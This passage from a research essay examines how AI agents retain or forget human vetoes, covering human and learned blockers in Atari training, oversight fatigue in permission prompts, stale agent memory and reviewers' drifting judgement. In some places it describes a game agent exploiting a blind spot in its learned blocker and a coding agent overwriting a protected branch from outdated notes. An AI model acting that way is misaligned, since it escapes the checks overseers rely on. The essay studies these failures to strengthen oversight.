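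Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the manager wants a certain chair or doesn't, and the manager's answer differs from their settled view 6% of the time. The answer then reveals 0.67 bits about that view instead of 1. At 20%, it reveals 0.28 bits. Choosing between patients is harder than approving a chair, so these figures may be too pessimistic for office purchases. But people are probably least consistent about proposals near the boundary, where their answers would otherwise be most informative. In the logistic model, a less consistent manager has a larger *s*, and doubling *s* cuts the information at the boundary to a quarter.

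### When an uncertain review pays for itself

An answer can carry a full bit of information and still be useless. If the office will never buy another chair, the agent gains nothing by learning exactly which chairs the manager would reject. Decision theorists define the *value of information* as the expected result of acting after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of acting without it.

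*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide when an AI agent should ask its user a question. The agent asks only if the value of the answer exceeds the burden on the user. A common alternative, asking until the agent's confidence passes some threshold, ignores how much is at stake. Dong and colleagues mixed a game of guessing animals, where a correct answer earned 1 point, with medical diagnosis, where it earned 10. With a small penalty for each question, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

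We can use the same reasoning to decide when the purchasing agent should propose a desk. Suppose an order the manager wants saves the office $20 of work, and one the manager doesn't want costs $10 in wasted attention. The agent estimates a 5% chance that the manager now wants desks.

Proposing one desk loses $8.50 on average (0.05 × $20 − 0.95 × $10), so an agent that considers only that order will not propose it. But if the manager approves, the agent can propose every later desk and save $20 each time. Because this happens 5% of the time, each later desk adds an average of $1 to the value of the first proposal. The first proposal is therefore worth making if the office will need at least nine more desks. With 30 more desks to come, it is worth $21.50, even though the agent expects to learn only 0.29 bits from the answer.

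The test requires more proposals when the manager is inconsistent. If 20% of the manager's answers contradict their settled view, one approval raises the agent's estimate that the manager wants desks from 5% to about 17%. Proposing a desk is worthwhile only above 33%, so a single answer can't change what the agent does next and has no value on its own. Two approvals in a row would raise the estimate to 46%. If the agent stopped after any veto and proposed every desk after two approvals, the test's expected benefit would cover its expected loss only if the office needed at least about 37 more desks.

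## Do systems forget past vetoes when new ones stop arriving?

An agent whose neural network keeps training can forget what the manager's earlier answers taught it, because each round of training adjusts the same internal numbers to fit the latest data. Machine-learning researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

Once the agent has stopped proposing standing desks, nothing in its new training data keeps its estimate for them low. Updates that improve its proposals for chairs and lamps can also change that estimate. If it rises far enough, the agent proposes a standing desk, gets another veto, and has to relearn not to propose them.

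*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes this cycle in agents that learn to play games. The paper explains that training on random samples of everything the agent has ever done does not prevent the cycle, because the cases the agent now avoids become a smaller and smaller share of the total. Cursor's Tab model has less protection, since each update uses only responses to the latest version's suggestions.

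### Four hours of blocking

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) give the clearest demonstration in *Trial without Error*. They wanted an agent to learn three Atari games without ever causing a "catastrophe", which they defined as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

For about the first four hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked each catastrophic action. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a separate classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and it took over the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. The agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared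 with 0.005 without oversight.

A comparison agent started with the same human blocking, then continued training with only penalties for catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any score the agent could get in a whole game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them completely.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted the forbidden move. It made 1.2 attempts per 100 games while it continued to learn. When they removed the randomness from its choices, the rate was higher, at 7.9. Switching off learning instead cut the rate to 0.3, and doing both cut it to zero. While the agent was learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 30%.

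Only an agent that had stopped learning avoided these lapses, and such an agent is little use to a manager whose tastes may change. Pong is also a hard case, because nothing in the ordinary game discourages a player from going near the bottom of the screen, so the agent could learn the rule only from the penalty. Many of an office manager's preferences are equally arbitrary, and an agent is probably more likely to forget them than a rule that its other data also support.

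These were small networks trained from scratch, and a large language model may retain more. But forgetting is still a problem, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) and *SafeAnchor* (2026) both explore ways to preserve a language model's safety training when the model is later trained on other material.

### Why rare vetoes cost so much labour

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time such a scheme needs:

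time = (time per decision) × (decisions per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per decision and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 decisions. The Blocker needed 120 examples, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 decisions. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days of continuous watching.

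If the purchasing agent proposed all 100 candidate orders each round, 120 vetoes would take fewer than three rounds and 240 reviews. Under the 90% rule, the same number of vetoes would take 240 rounds and 2,400 reviews. Saunders and colleagues point out that a faster learner can make this worse because it stops producing examples sooner. They suggest using agents that explore aggressively at the start, so that the human sees many catastrophes early.

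### A separate memory for danger

Lipton and colleagues had proposed a remedy called *intrinsic fear* a year earlier. The system saves the few moments before each catastrophe in a "danger" store that it never empties. A second network, the fear model, always trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, however rare catastrophes have become. It predicts the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps, and the main agent loses reward in proportion to that chance.

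In one test, a player earned more for standing higher on a hill but died by walking off the edge. A standard agent learned to play well, then began always walking towards the edge. Every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Results on Atari games were less consistent. In Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored higher but died about as often.

Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the standard agent its old catastrophes more often, but found no improvement. They concluded that the agent needs a warning zone around each catastrophe. The zone acts as a margin, which helps the agent remember the boundary better but also keeps it further away.

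### Vetoes in plain view

Language models can repeat a rejected proposal even when they have had no further training and the rejection is in the text they are given. In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) asked three open models to improve a program that operates phone apps. At each step the model chose one of 40 possible edits, and an automatic test, rather than a person, rejected any edit that did not raise the program's accuracy by more than two percentage points. The model could see its past attempts and which ones had failed.

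Chen and colleagues then took 120 points from these runs and asked the models to choose again with different information.

| What the model saw | How often it chose a rejected edit |
|---|---|
| No history | 51% |
| The ordinary history, with rejections marked | 30% |
| The history, plus a sentence listing edits already in use or already rejected | 9% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to propose any of them | 3% |

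Listing the same edits without mentioning rejection lowered the 30% by only about six points, so most of the improvement came from labeling them as rejected. The final drop, from 9% to 3%, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and nearly all of it came from one model, Mistral. The averages also combine very different results across models. Seeing the history made two of them much less likely to repeat a rejected edit but made Mistral more likely to repeat one.

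When the researchers picked the rejected edits, mostly at random, the models chose one in only 5 of 180 trials. In their own runs, the models repeated a rejected edit in 329 of 924 steps. They had favoured those edits in the first place, and still favoured them when the history was removed. The purchasing agent's vetoes have the same bias, because it only proposes orders that it expects the manager to approve. A developer who wants to know whether the agent has retained its vetoes should therefore test it on its own rejected proposals.

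### Giving rare vetoes more weight

If vetoes are becoming a smaller share of the data, a developer can give each one more weight in training. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) does this for robot arms with a system called Sirius. A person watches the robot work and takes control when it is about to fail. Sirius then sorts the recorded actions into four types and sets how much each type contributes to training. Each action's weight is its type's intended share divided by that type's actual share of the data. The table applies Sirius's rules to invented data shares.

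| Type of action | Share of the data | Share of the training | Weight of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Robot working alone | 82% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Robot in the two seconds or so before a takeover | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Human intervention | 5% | 50% | 10 |

The moments before a person takes over get no weight because the person had presumably seen the robot going wrong and needed time to react. In simulation, success peaked when interventions made up half of the training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the interventions and a larger one makes the training data too uniform.

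Under this rule, interventions keep their influence however rare they become. But if they fell from 5% of the data to 0.5%, each would have a weight of 100, and half of the training would depend on a small number of human decisions. Answers that conflict with a reviewer's settled view, like some that Keswani and colleagues' volunteers gave, would then do much more damage.

Liu and colleagues also tested which runs to delete when storage is limited. They capped the store at 500 runs, which was 15% of the data for one task and 30% for another. Of five deletion policies, only deleting the runs with the fewest interventions first performed as well as keeping everything. Deleting the oldest runs first did worse. But a single operator judged each task and the goal never changed. The correct way to insert a gear stays the same, so an old intervention could not go out of date.

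*DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same 50% rule to robot hands, keeping only the data from the last takeover to the end of the task. Success rates on two tasks were 20% and 30% higher than with the same amount of ordinary demonstration data.

*ROVE* (2026) suggests that human interventions are not always good examples to copy. When people take over a humanoid robot, they often hesitate or pull back while they adjust to its position. A method that copied all of their actions did worse than the policy trained only on demonstrations. Placing the penalty at the start of the takeover, instead of after the person had adjusted, cut success at wiping a whiteboard from 65% to 50% with other settings equal.

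*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from the moments when nobody intervenes. Its model assumes that a person takes over when their own action would be enough better than the one they expect from the robot to justify the effort of stepping in. Leaving the robot alone is therefore evidence of approval when stepping in is easy, but when it is hard, the person may be putting up with mediocre work. Similarly, a manager may approve orders because refusing them takes too long.

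A veto usually contains less information than a human intervention on a robot, which shows what the robot should have done instead. Giving a vetoed desk ten times the weight teaches the agent to avoid that desk more strongly, but not what to buy instead. A manager who corrected the order rather than refusing it would show the agent both what to avoid and what to buy.

### Three places to keep a veto

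A developer can store a veto as a training example, as a written rule or memory that the agent reads, or as a case in a fixed test that runs on every new version.

| Stored as | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | Changes the agent's estimates, including those for similar proposals | Fades without replay or extra weight, and is hard to withdraw later |
| Written rule or memory | Gives the agent a record that people can also read and edit | The agent may not follow it |
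| Fixed test case | Shows whether a new version repeats an old mistake | Covers only the listed cases and does not change the agent |

Written rules are the easiest to maintain, but agents often ignore them. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turned users' corrections of a coding agent into 19 new tasks with 29 checks. With no record of the corrections, six models satisfied 31.6% of the checks. A standard memory tool raised this to 42.5%, and including all the rules in the model's context raised it to 55.0%. The best result, 70.1%, came from rules that stated when they applied and how to check them, combined with a checker that tested the agent's work as it went along. Some models acknowledged a correction, or repeated it in their plans, and then broke it.

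Vetoes may be especially hard to keep as rules because they are prohibitions. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), the worst-affected model obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation and 20% at the twenty-fifth, while it obeyed instructions to always do something 100% of the time throughout. One possible reason is that a model's earlier replies contain examples of it following an "always" rule, but no visible examples of it obeying a prohibition. Reminders when the model is about to act may help. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that they fixed several failures that developed in long sessions when the instructions appeared only at the start.

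A fixed test set is the most direct check for forgetting, because it doesn't depend on the agent repeating a vetoed proposal in real use. A developer could have run one on each version of the Pong agent and held back any version that gave the forbidden move a 30% chance. Zhou and colleagues' 29 checks would serve the same purpose for a coding agent. Since each method makes up for a weakness of the others, a careful developer would use all three and keep the original record of the veto, because each can be rebuilt from it.

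### When the old veto is wrong

One advantage of forgetting is that a system can discover when a preference has changed. An agent that forgot its vetoes would eventually propose another standing desk and learn that the manager now had room for one. The better a system remembers its vetoes, the longer it can go without asking again, and the longer it can enforce a preference the manager no longer holds.

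The guarantee behind intrinsic fear has this limitation. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best possible agent would enter the danger zone with a probability of at most *ε*, the fear penalty lowers the learner's average reward by at most *λε*, where *λ* is the size of the penalty. The loss is therefore tiny while the manager almost never wants desks. Once the manager wants them regularly, *ε* is large and the guarantee is weak.

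AI agents are also poor at noticing that a record is out of date, even when they have evidence. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it outright. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg and later asks for help planning the week's commute. The best model tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. In one memory system, the search for memories related to a new remark found the outdated one 60.5% of the time, but the system marked only 3.3% of the outdated memories it found as needing an update.

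Chao and colleagues then built a memory that labels each record as active, stale or unknown when new information arrives. This raised one older model's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. *StateWise* (2026) describes similar failures among coding agents. One agent overwrote a protected branch because its notes still listed the branch as unprotected.

The desk case is harder than these because the agent may receive no new evidence about desks. A rule system like Zhou and colleagues' removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it, and a manager who never sees a desk proposed has little reason to do that.

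Dates help with this because the agent can give older answers less weight. Suppose its record for desks is 19 vetoes and one approval, and it halves the weight of every answer each year. Suppose it also starts every kind of purchase with a default record of one veto and one approval, which keeps its full weight. Its estimate that the manager would approve a desk starts at 9% and rises to 12.5% after one year, 18% after two and 25% after three. An agent on the 25% rule would then propose a desk again. Without the default record, the vetoes and the approval would lose weight together, and the estimate would stay at 5%.

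Ageing every veto at the same rate would be a mistake, though. The manager may have refused desks because the old office was too small, and a certain supplier because it had committed fraud. Only the first veto should lapse when the office moves, so the system should record the reason for each veto as well as its date. Saunders and colleagues suggested in 2017 that explanations of why an action was catastrophic might let a system learn from fewer examples, though they would take more work for the person giving them.

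A system can also try to infer the reason for a veto. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses an AI model to propose several explanations for why a person corrected a robot, tests each against all the other corrections, and chooses explanations that are neither too narrow nor too permissive. This method needs many corrections, and a reviewer who rarely vetoes anything supplies few. For an office manager, a box for typing a short reason would be simpler and more reliable.

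When the reason for a veto no longer applies, the developer should mark the veto as retired but keep it on record. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) describes a log for coding agents in which the system only adds entries, and a later decision can explicitly retire an earlier one. Such a log would still show that the manager once refused desks, which would be useful if the office moved back to a smaller building.

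Re-checking old records can take less work than collecting new ones. In Road Runner, an early version of the Blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found that it could die for extra points at the top of the screen, where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues reviewed the 20,000 frames of human decisions and corrected the mistakes in 20 minutes, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. They could find these mistakes by rereading the records because the labels had been wrong from the start. But a veto that was right when the manager gave it will always look right in the log, so checking whether it still holds means asking the manager.

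## Which changes in human preferences go undetected?

An agent that never asks the manager about old vetoes learns that the manager's preferences have changed only when the manager answers one of its proposals differently. Some changes soon lead to a different answer and others never do, which depends most on the direction of the change.

### Stricter and looser

Suppose every purchase has a boldness from 0 to 1, with the office's usual printer paper near 0 and a sculpture for the lobby near 1. The manager accepts anything up to 0.70. The agent keeps a margin of 0.10, so it always proposes purchases at 0.60. The manager's boundary then starts to move by 0.001 with each proposal, and nobody tells the agent.

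If the manager becomes stricter, the boundary after *n* proposals is 0.70 − 0.001*n*. It reaches 0.60 after 100 proposals, and the manager vetoes the next one. Every earlier proposal was acceptable when the agent made it. The number of proposals before a veto is the margin divided by the drift per proposal, so a margin of 0.20 would have lasted 200 proposals. If the agent now moves to 0.50, it has about 100 more proposals before the next veto, and it can keep following the manager downwards with one veto per 100 proposals.

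If the manager becomes more permissive, the boundary moves away from the agent's proposals. The table shows the manager's answers if the agent stays at 0.60.

| Proposals so far | Boundary if stricter | Answer | Boundary if looser | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | approve | 0.70 | approve |
| 50 | 0.65 | approve | 0.75 | approve |
| 150 | 0.55 | veto | 0.85 | approve |
| 300 | 0.40 | veto | 1.00 | approve |

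After 300 proposals, the more permissive manager would accept anything, but the agent is still proposing at 0.60. A manager whose boundary had never moved would have given the same answers, so no analysis of those answers could reveal the change, and the agent stays too cautious permanently.

Preferences that tighten and then relax also have a lasting effect. Suppose the manager's boundary falls from 0.70 to 0.55 during a lean year and then recovers. The agent gets a veto during the fall and moves to 0.50, but it gets no signal to move back up. An agent that learns only from vetoes therefore keeps following the strictest preferences it has encountered.

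The model assumes a sharp boundary. A real manager is less consistent, so vetoes would still give some information about changes in the boundary. Suppose the manager approves 95% of proposals that are 0.10 inside the boundary, following the logistic curve used earlier for chairs. The agent would get about 5 vetoes in 100 proposals if the boundary were fixed, about 21 if it were tightening, and about 1.5, then almost none, if it were loosening. A developer could notice after a few hundred proposals that the vetoes had stopped. But they would also stop if the agent had improved or the manager had quit reading the proposals, and a developer who wants fewer vetoes has no reason to be suspicious. With a margin wide enough for 99% approval, even a fixed boundary would produce only about three vetoes in 300 proposals, too few for their disappearance to be much evidence of a change.

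The same asymmetry appears in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) explains that standard methods try the inferior options too rarely to notice when one of them improves. Methods for changing conditions therefore usually force the learner to try every option regularly, including the method in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026). One method without forced trials was built for rewards that can only fall, where the options worth watching are the ones the learner is already using.

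*Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (2021) studies a version of this problem in which a seller sets prices for a buyer whose valuation drifts slowly. The seller finds out that a price is too high by losing a sale, but if the price is too low, every sale goes through and the seller never learns that the buyer would now pay more.

This asymmetry is reassuring for anyone mainly worried about harm, because the undetected changes only make the agent more cautious than necessary. But this is true only if one scale captures everything the manager cares about and the manager reads every proposal carefully.

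### Harm that brings no veto

Vetoes show which options the manager will not accept, but not how the manager ranks the rest. Suppose the manager used to want the cheapest chairs, but two colleagues have since developed back pain. The manager would now much prefer adjustable chairs, but would still approve a basic one because a new employee needs somewhere to sit. The agent keeps drafting orders for basic chairs, the manager keeps approving them, and more of the staff end up with sore backs. People often accept an option that isn't the one they would prefer. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which models how users communicate with generative AI, gives the example of someone who accepts an email that is slightly off because getting it exactly right is not worth the time.

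A change in preferences can also go undetected when it concerns a feature that the agent never varies. Say the agent has always ordered everything by next-day courier, and the company then adopts a climate target. The manager would now object to next-day delivery of non-urgent items, but the order form shows the item and the price, and the manager may never think of delivery as a choice. *DimSteer* (2026), which describes a writing tool, makes the similar point that a writer may not realise they want a warmer message until the tool offers warmth as a setting.

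Even if a manager notices the couriers and vetoes some orders because of them, the agent may not learn the reason. The approved orders also came by courier, so the delivery method doesn't distinguish them from the vetoed ones. The agent is more likely to conclude that the manager likes lamps less, and it will order fewer lamps and keep using the courier.

Standing approvals remove the veto altogether. Suppose the manager has told the agent to buy anything under $200 without asking, and the agent reorders a $12 cleaning spray every month. The spray worsens a new colleague's asthma. The manager would now refuse the spray, but the agent doesn't need to ask. In coding, Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Narrow standing rules also take effect before the automated classifier that now checks actions by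 default. If a programmer allowed a command for publishing a website while the site was a private draft, the rule would still apply after the site opened to customers.

Finally, the reviewer may see the proposal without really looking at it. Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

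Suppose a budget cut means the manager no longer wants to pay for catered lunches, but the manager approves orders between emails and catches only 5% of the unwanted ones. On average, the office will pay for 19 unwanted lunches before the first veto. Even then, the agent may not change. If it proposes anything with at least a 90% chance of approval, it will carry on, because the manager still approves 95% of lunches. If the manager caught 13.6%, the approval rate would fall to about 86% and the agent would eventually stop. An agent with a 50% threshold would carry on in both cases. Managers spending their own budget may well be more careful than paid testers with nothing at stake, but the agent cannot tell a careless approval from a considered one.

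### Can the manager just announce the change?

A manager who now has room for standing desks can tell the agent so in one sentence. This takes less effort than any testing by the agent, and it is probably the best remedy when the manager knows about the change.

There is good evidence that AI models detect a changed preference more easily when the user states it plainly. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on six months of simulated conversations for each of 360 users, who mentioned events that changed their preferences without stating the new preference. For example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. The models had to choose which of five replies suited the user best. The best model was right 52.8% of the time, and all 25 chose the reply that fitted the old preference more often than if their errors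 had been spread evenly.

On 200 of these questions, the researchers gave two newer models only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 27% to 49% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58% to 69%. People needed less help, and in a separate check on 60 questions, the majority of three people worked out the new preference from the event in 87% of cases. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models got wrong without seeing the history. But the results suggest that the manager shouldn't just mention the office move and leave the agent to infer the new preference.

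The trouble is that people have many changes to announce. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the planned events that happened, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The number that moved in these cases averaged about 2.6, so someone who went through 20 planned events would have about nine large changes to report.

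That may be an overestimate, because people's ratings also vary when nothing has changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. They calculated that a person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before anyone could be confident that their view had changed. Some of the movement in the 13-week study is presumably this kind of noise. Its participants were also nearly all under 40, and most worked in data annotation or AI training. Even so, most people would not report every change, and would be least likely to report small ones.

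People often don't know what they would reject until they see a case. In *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, they could state a preference or first ask for examples or an explanation. None could state a preference on all ten without help. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

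The next experiment used simulated shoppers who begin with only a few of their preferences formed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given a complete list of preferences. When it instead talked to the shoppers for five turns and they chose from its recommendations, they ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time.

Developers who use language models in their products have the same difficulty. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners mark a language model's answers as good or bad. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the answers but worked them out by grading, and some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) similarly notes that people using creative or planning tools often revise their goals after seeing examples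 or trade-offs.

Examples may shape a person's boundary as well as reveal it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people changed their criteria after seeing output, but questions how much of this was real drift and how much was a reaction to the particular examples. If a manager warms to standing desks because the agent keeps showing them, the agent has partly created the preference it was trying to discover. This makes little difference to the objection, because a manager can't announce a preference before seeing the desk that reveals or creates it.

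Announcements should work well for changes with an obvious cause, such as an office move or a budget cut. They will miss the lamp that the manager would love but has never thought of. They also depend on the manager remembering what the agent does, and the person who approved the cleaning spray two years ago may have forgotten that the agent still buys it.

### Asking first and being corrected

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, researchers at Meta, Princeton and Duke tested how well an agent adapts when its users' preferences change. Their framework, PAHF, gives the agent a written memory of each user's preferences. The agent adds to it by asking a question before acting, if its memory doesn't settle what the user wants, and by receiving the user's correction afterwards, if it did the wrong thing. The researchers compared this agent with one that could only ask, one that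 could only receive corrections, and one with no memory.

The experiment had four phases:

1. **Initial learning.** The agent starts with an empty memory and learns each user's preferences over repeated runs through the same scenarios.
2. **First test.** The agent faces new scenarios and gets no feedback, so it has to rely on its memory.
3. **Drift.** The phase 1 scenarios return, but each user now has different preferences. The agent gets feedback again.
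4. **Second test.** The phase 2 scenarios return under the new preferences, again without feedback.

The researchers built two benchmarks in which language models play the users. In one, a robot in a home or office serves 40 users, each with 30 scenarios per phase. It reads a description of the scene and chooses an action from a list, such as which drink to fetch. Preferences depend on the situation. For example, a user called Alex normally wants black coffee but prefers herbal tea when drowsy, and after the change wants an energy drink when drowsy. In the other benchmark, an agent shops for 20 users, each with 45 scenarios per phase. It picks one of three products or buys nothing. A product is acceptable only if all its features are, and many of the wrong products have just one unacceptable feature.

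The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent got right in the two test phases.

| Agent | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrected after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

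The right answers changed between the two tests, and the new ones may be easier or harder to guess, so the fair comparison is between agents in the same column. In the robot tasks, asking first helped a lot before the change, but afterwards the agent with this strategy scored nine points below one with no memory. Its memory was full of notes that stated the old preferences as certain, so it found no reason to ask. This result held with a different model as the agent or as the user.

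The ask-first agent did much better in shopping, where it beat the agent with no memory by 29 points after the change. This may be because products have several features and the agent could ask only one question per task, so gaps in its memory still prompted it to ask. An agent that asks only when it is unsure can pick up some changes, provided it is unsure about the preferences that changed.

Most of the recovery came from correction after the agent acted. Adding questions made no clear difference in the robot tasks after the change and added about three points in shopping. The questions were more useful early on, when they spared the user some of the agent's wrong guesses.

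The researchers also prove that an agent needs corrections even when it is sure of itself. Suppose the right action changes once in *T* rounds, and the change is equally likely to happen at any moment. An agent that sees no need to ask, and doesn't learn from corrections, behaves the same way whenever the change happens. By round *t*, the change has happened with probability *t*/*T*, so the agent is wrong with that probability if it sticks to the old action, and with probability 1 − *t*/*T* if it switches to the new one. Even if it always picks the action less likely to be wrong, it will be wrong in about a quarter of all rounds on average. An agent that updates after its first correction makes only one mistake per change.

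### What simulated users can show

The proof and the experiments both assume that a user corrects every mistake. In the robot tasks, a mistake is any choice other than the user's favourite for the situation, so a simulated user who has switched from herbal tea to coffee says so when the robot brings tea. A real person might just drink the tea. The shopping benchmark also checks the agent's decision to buy nothing, so the simulated user can object when the agent is too cautious. The office manager gives no such feedback on desks the agent never proposes. The experiments therefore show how an agent adapts only to changes that users reveal. They don't cover cases where users become willing to accept what they used to reject, where their favourite changes but the old option remains tolerable, or where they approve something without thinking about it.

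With simulated users, researchers know exactly what each user wants and when those preferences changed, which nobody knows about a real person. They can also replay the same scenarios with different preferences and add or remove one kind of feedback at a time. The ask-first agent's failure is convincing because it comes from the agent's own rule for when to ask, so more realistic users would not have made it ask.

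How much corrections help is less certain, because it depends on how people behave when an agent gets something wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 AI models playing the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same agent serving them. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with the simulated customers. The simulated customers were politer, gave more information up front, and were more likely to try another approach than to complain when something went wrong. They also rated the service more generously.

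In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the success rate of a retail agent varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Both studies concern customer service, so their results may not apply to an agent that works for the same person for months.

PAHF's corrections were probably more reliable than people's would be. In the shopping tasks, a fixed set of rules checked every purchase and identified the feature that was wrong, so no mistake went unnoticed. The researchers acknowledge that real feedback can be inconsistent or mistaken, and that PAHF handles this only with basic filtering. A reviewer like the testers in Anthropic's study, most of whom approved a dangerous command, would have given the agent far fewer corrections to learn from.

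## Do reviewers judge differently when objectionable proposals become rare?

As an agent learns from vetoes, its reviewer sees fewer objectionable proposals. At first, half the orders the manager reviews might be objectionable, and a year later only 2%. This share is called the *prevalence* of objectionable orders. Psychologists have studied how a fall in prevalence affects judgement. In some experiments people began to object to things they used to accept, and in others they stopped noticing things they would still object to.

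### An ethics board with less to reject

The last of the seven experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) is the closest to reviewing an AI's proposals. In it, 84 Harvard students played members of an ethics board, reading 240 short proposals for scientific studies one at a time and approving or rejecting each.

The researchers had first asked 356 people online to rate whether each of a larger set of proposals should be allowed, on a seven-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". They counted a proposal as ethical if its average rating was above 6, unethical if it was 4 or lower, and ambiguous otherwise. In one ethical proposal, volunteers would list cities they would like to visit. In an ambiguous one, they would receive a plant described as a remedy for itching that would actually make them itch. In an unethical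 one, they would be asked to lick frozen faeces.

For half of the students, each kind of proposal made up a third of the total throughout. For the other half, the unethical share was a third for the first 96 proposals, then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. By the end, these students were rejecting ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start, while the students whose mix stayed the same were not. The first group's idea of "unethical" had widened to include proposals they would earlier have let through, which Levari and colleagues call *prevalence-induced concept change*.

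In the other six experiments, students judged whether dots were blue or purple, or whether faces looked threatening. The table's last column gives the coefficient for how much their answers shifted over the session compared with a group whose mix never changed. A positive number means the concept widened.

| What people judged | Participants | Change in prevalence | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
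| Blue dots | 21 | 50% to 6% | 12.5 |
| Blue dots, with a warning that they would become rarer | 39 | 50% to 6% | 21.7 |
| Blue dots, with no instruction | 91 in the whole study | 50% to 6% | 22.0 |
| Blue dots, with an instruction to be consistent | same study | 50% to 6% | 27.8 |
| Blue dots, with the instruction and a possible bonus | same study | 50% to 6% | 15.3 |
| Blue dots, with a gradual fall | 37 in the whole study | 50% to 6% | 15.9 |
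| Blue dots, with a sudden fall | same study | 50% to 6% | 15.3 |
| Blue dots, becoming more common | 22 | 6% to 50% | −8.1 |
| Threatening faces | 48 | 50% to 6% | 4.8 |
| Unethical proposals | 84 | 33% to 4% | 5.1 |

The coefficients can be compared only within a study, and none converts directly into a number of extra rejections. They show that warnings and instructions did not stop the shift. Asking people to give the same answer when they saw the same dot again made the shift slightly larger. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants made it about 30% smaller than with no instruction, but did not remove it. A manager who knows the agent has improved and tries to keep to the old standard may therefore still drift from it.

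One explanation is that people judge things partly by comparison with what they have seen recently. Once the worst proposals are gone, the itching plant is among the worst that remain. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, review this account and report evidence for it. The effect shrank or vanished when researchers extended the range of examples to keep the ambiguous items in the same relative position. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes two further experiments with colours, in which a 1965 model of this kind predicted how large the shift would be and how it would develop.

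The effect may be weaker outside such tasks. In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) showed 138 students 240 statements about a person's behaviour, on the same schedule as the ethics-board experiment, and asked whether each described a mental illness. The students' concept of mental illness widened, but the effect was small, and the researchers calculate that a study of this size would detect such an effect only about 65% of the time. Albrecht and Spektor point to studies in which the shift appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's, which a purely automatic process would not explain.

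### Missing what is rare

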